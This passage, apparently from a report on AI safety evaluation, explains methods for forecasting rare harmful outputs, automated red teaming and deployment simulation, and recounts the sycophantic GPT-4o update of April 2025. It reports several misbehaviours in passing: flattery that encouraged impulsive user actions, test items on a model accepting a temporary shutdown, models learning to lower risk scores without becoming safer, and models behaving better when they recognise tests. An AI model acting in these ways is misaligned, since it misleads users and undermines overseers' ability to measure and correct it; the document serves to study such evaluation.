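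They also varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a task such as sales or medical advice. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions, such as whether to make a change that would temporarily shut it down. They used samples in which no system prompt made the unwanted choice more likely than the other to forecast how often a system prompt would do so. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, while those of the simpler method were off by a factor of more than 10,000.

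The method assumes that the highest scores continue along a straight line and that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. The experiments covered increases of at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is an increase of six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but checking this with billions of test prompts would be impractical.

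Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real users' prompts that had been labelled toxic. They measured the probability that each of eleven models, with 270 million to 32 billion weights, began its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven.

One possible reason is that a small sample can miss a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a million test prompts will probably include none, but ten billion prompts in use will include about a hundred. A line fitted to the other prompts contains no information about these. Jones and colleagues used a single instruction to produce all the requests for a given substance, so the requests may have been more alike than those of real users. A tester of the digit reader who has never seen a crossed 7 has the same problem.

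Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They trained models so that the highest scores in a large set of prompts lay closer to the line fitted to a small one. On the password task, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold for passwords kept out of training. But the training prompts included the rare kinds that the small samples usually missed, so developers need examples of those kinds before they can train a model this way. The largest model they trained had 8 billion weights. They warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

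### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Jones and colleagues ask how risky the worst prompt is. Wu and Hilton estimate how often a random prompt produces a particular output, even when the probability is less than one in a million.

They used small language models with one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The prompts came from eight simple recipes, such as random English words or random hexadecimal characters. For each recipe and model, they chose 256 output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would nearly always find no examples of the chosen token.

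Their more successful approach, importance sampling, draws prompts from a different distribution in which the rare output is more common. If a prompt *x* has probability *p*(*x*) under the original distribution and *q*(*x*) under the new one, each success counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1. Suppose only one prompt produces the output, and its probability is one in a million under the original distribution and one in ten under the new one. A thousand samples then contain about 100 successes, each counting as 0.00001, so the average is about one in a million, which matches the original probability.

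Wu and Hilton also tried quadratic logit decomposition, which, unlike importance sampling, does not have to find prompts that produce the output. It records the network's last internal activations for *n* random prompts and splits each prompt's activations into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives *n*² artificial sets of activations, and counts how many would produce the output. With 65,536 prompts, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, but the count is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

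Importance sampling gave better estimates than this method, and both were better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a use for methods that need no examples. For instance, if a program scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function, finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, but one can easily estimate that output's probability by treating the outputs as random.

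*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no example of the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero. The other approach recombines two parts of the activations as if they were independent, which they are not, so its estimates tend to be too high. Parulekar and Liu's alternative method reaches the rare output through a series of intermediate levels and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each level to the next. For example, six steps with a probability of one in ten each give a total probability of one in a million, and each step is common enough to measure.

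When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because its estimates were high. Parulekar and Liu also used small models, simple prompts and single output tokens. Wu and Hilton call such outputs unrealistic, since a developer could easily filter out one forbidden token, while the behaviours people worry about involve long answers or a series of actions.

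In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply a similar series of levels to whole answers, without needing access to the model's activations. They score each answer with a formula that measures its length or how much it repeats itself. They tested ten models with published weights and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimated the probabilities of extreme answers with as few as 200 evaluations.

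Eshra and colleagues generate prompts from random numbers, which a program converts into tokens using the vocabulary of a separate language model. Changing the separate model changes the distribution of prompts, and the estimated probabilities varied substantially when they did this. They therefore present the estimates as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as failure rates in use. Estimating a failure rate in use requires an operational profile, as it does for the digit reader at two post offices.

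### When another model writes the tests

Testers can have one language model write test scenarios for another. According to Eshra and colleagues, Bloom, a 2025 tool, measures how often a specified behaviour occurs across generated scenarios and how severe it is. Generating scenarios takes much less work than writing them by hand, but someone still has to specify the behaviour.

Other programs search for prompts that cause severe and varied failures, a practice called automated red teaming. Eshra and colleagues note that this search can show where and how a model fails, but not how likely those failures are in a given distribution of prompts, because it deliberately favours prompts that cause them. Jones and colleagues add that a search may find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others because it explores the wrong kinds of prompt.

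A large number of scenarios is therefore not evidence of breadth, because a hundred thousand variations on one instruction can still leave out whole kinds of conversation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025, making it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

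OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release.

| Check | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality | generally good | not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | users seemed to like the update | no suitable measure of sycophancy |
| Safety tests | did not block the release | mostly about direct harm by malicious users |
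| Conversations with expert testers | some felt the model was "slightly off" | nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The company trusted the positive results over the experts' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

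The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. That preference could have encouraged sycophancy in training and also hidden it in the trial before release, which relied partly on user ratings.

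OpenAI's tests did not grade answers for sycophancy, so running more prompts through them would not have helped much. OpenAI also did not need methods for estimating rare outputs, because the failure was common enough to be recognised within days. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release even when the evidence is only qualitative.

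### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* announced another check, which simulates a model's deployment before its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, explains that most safety tests cover too little, do not represent real use and are generally recognisable as tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a user.

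Williams and colleagues take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details and have the new model write the next reply. Developers then check the replies for unwanted behaviour. Williams and colleagues point out that this tests ordinary conversations without requiring anyone to foresee every way the model could fail. Developers can also predict failure rates before release and later compare them with the actual rates.

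In tests with GPT-5 models, the simulation correctly predicted 92% of the time whether failures would become more or less common, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Predicting the direction of change is easier than predicting the failure rate.

The method still needs a judge that can recognise the unwanted behaviour, and old conversations may not include new ways of using a model. Replies that involve tools are the hardest to simulate, because the tester may have to recreate files or websites that have since changed. Replaying a million conversations will also probably miss a failure that occurs once in a hundred million.
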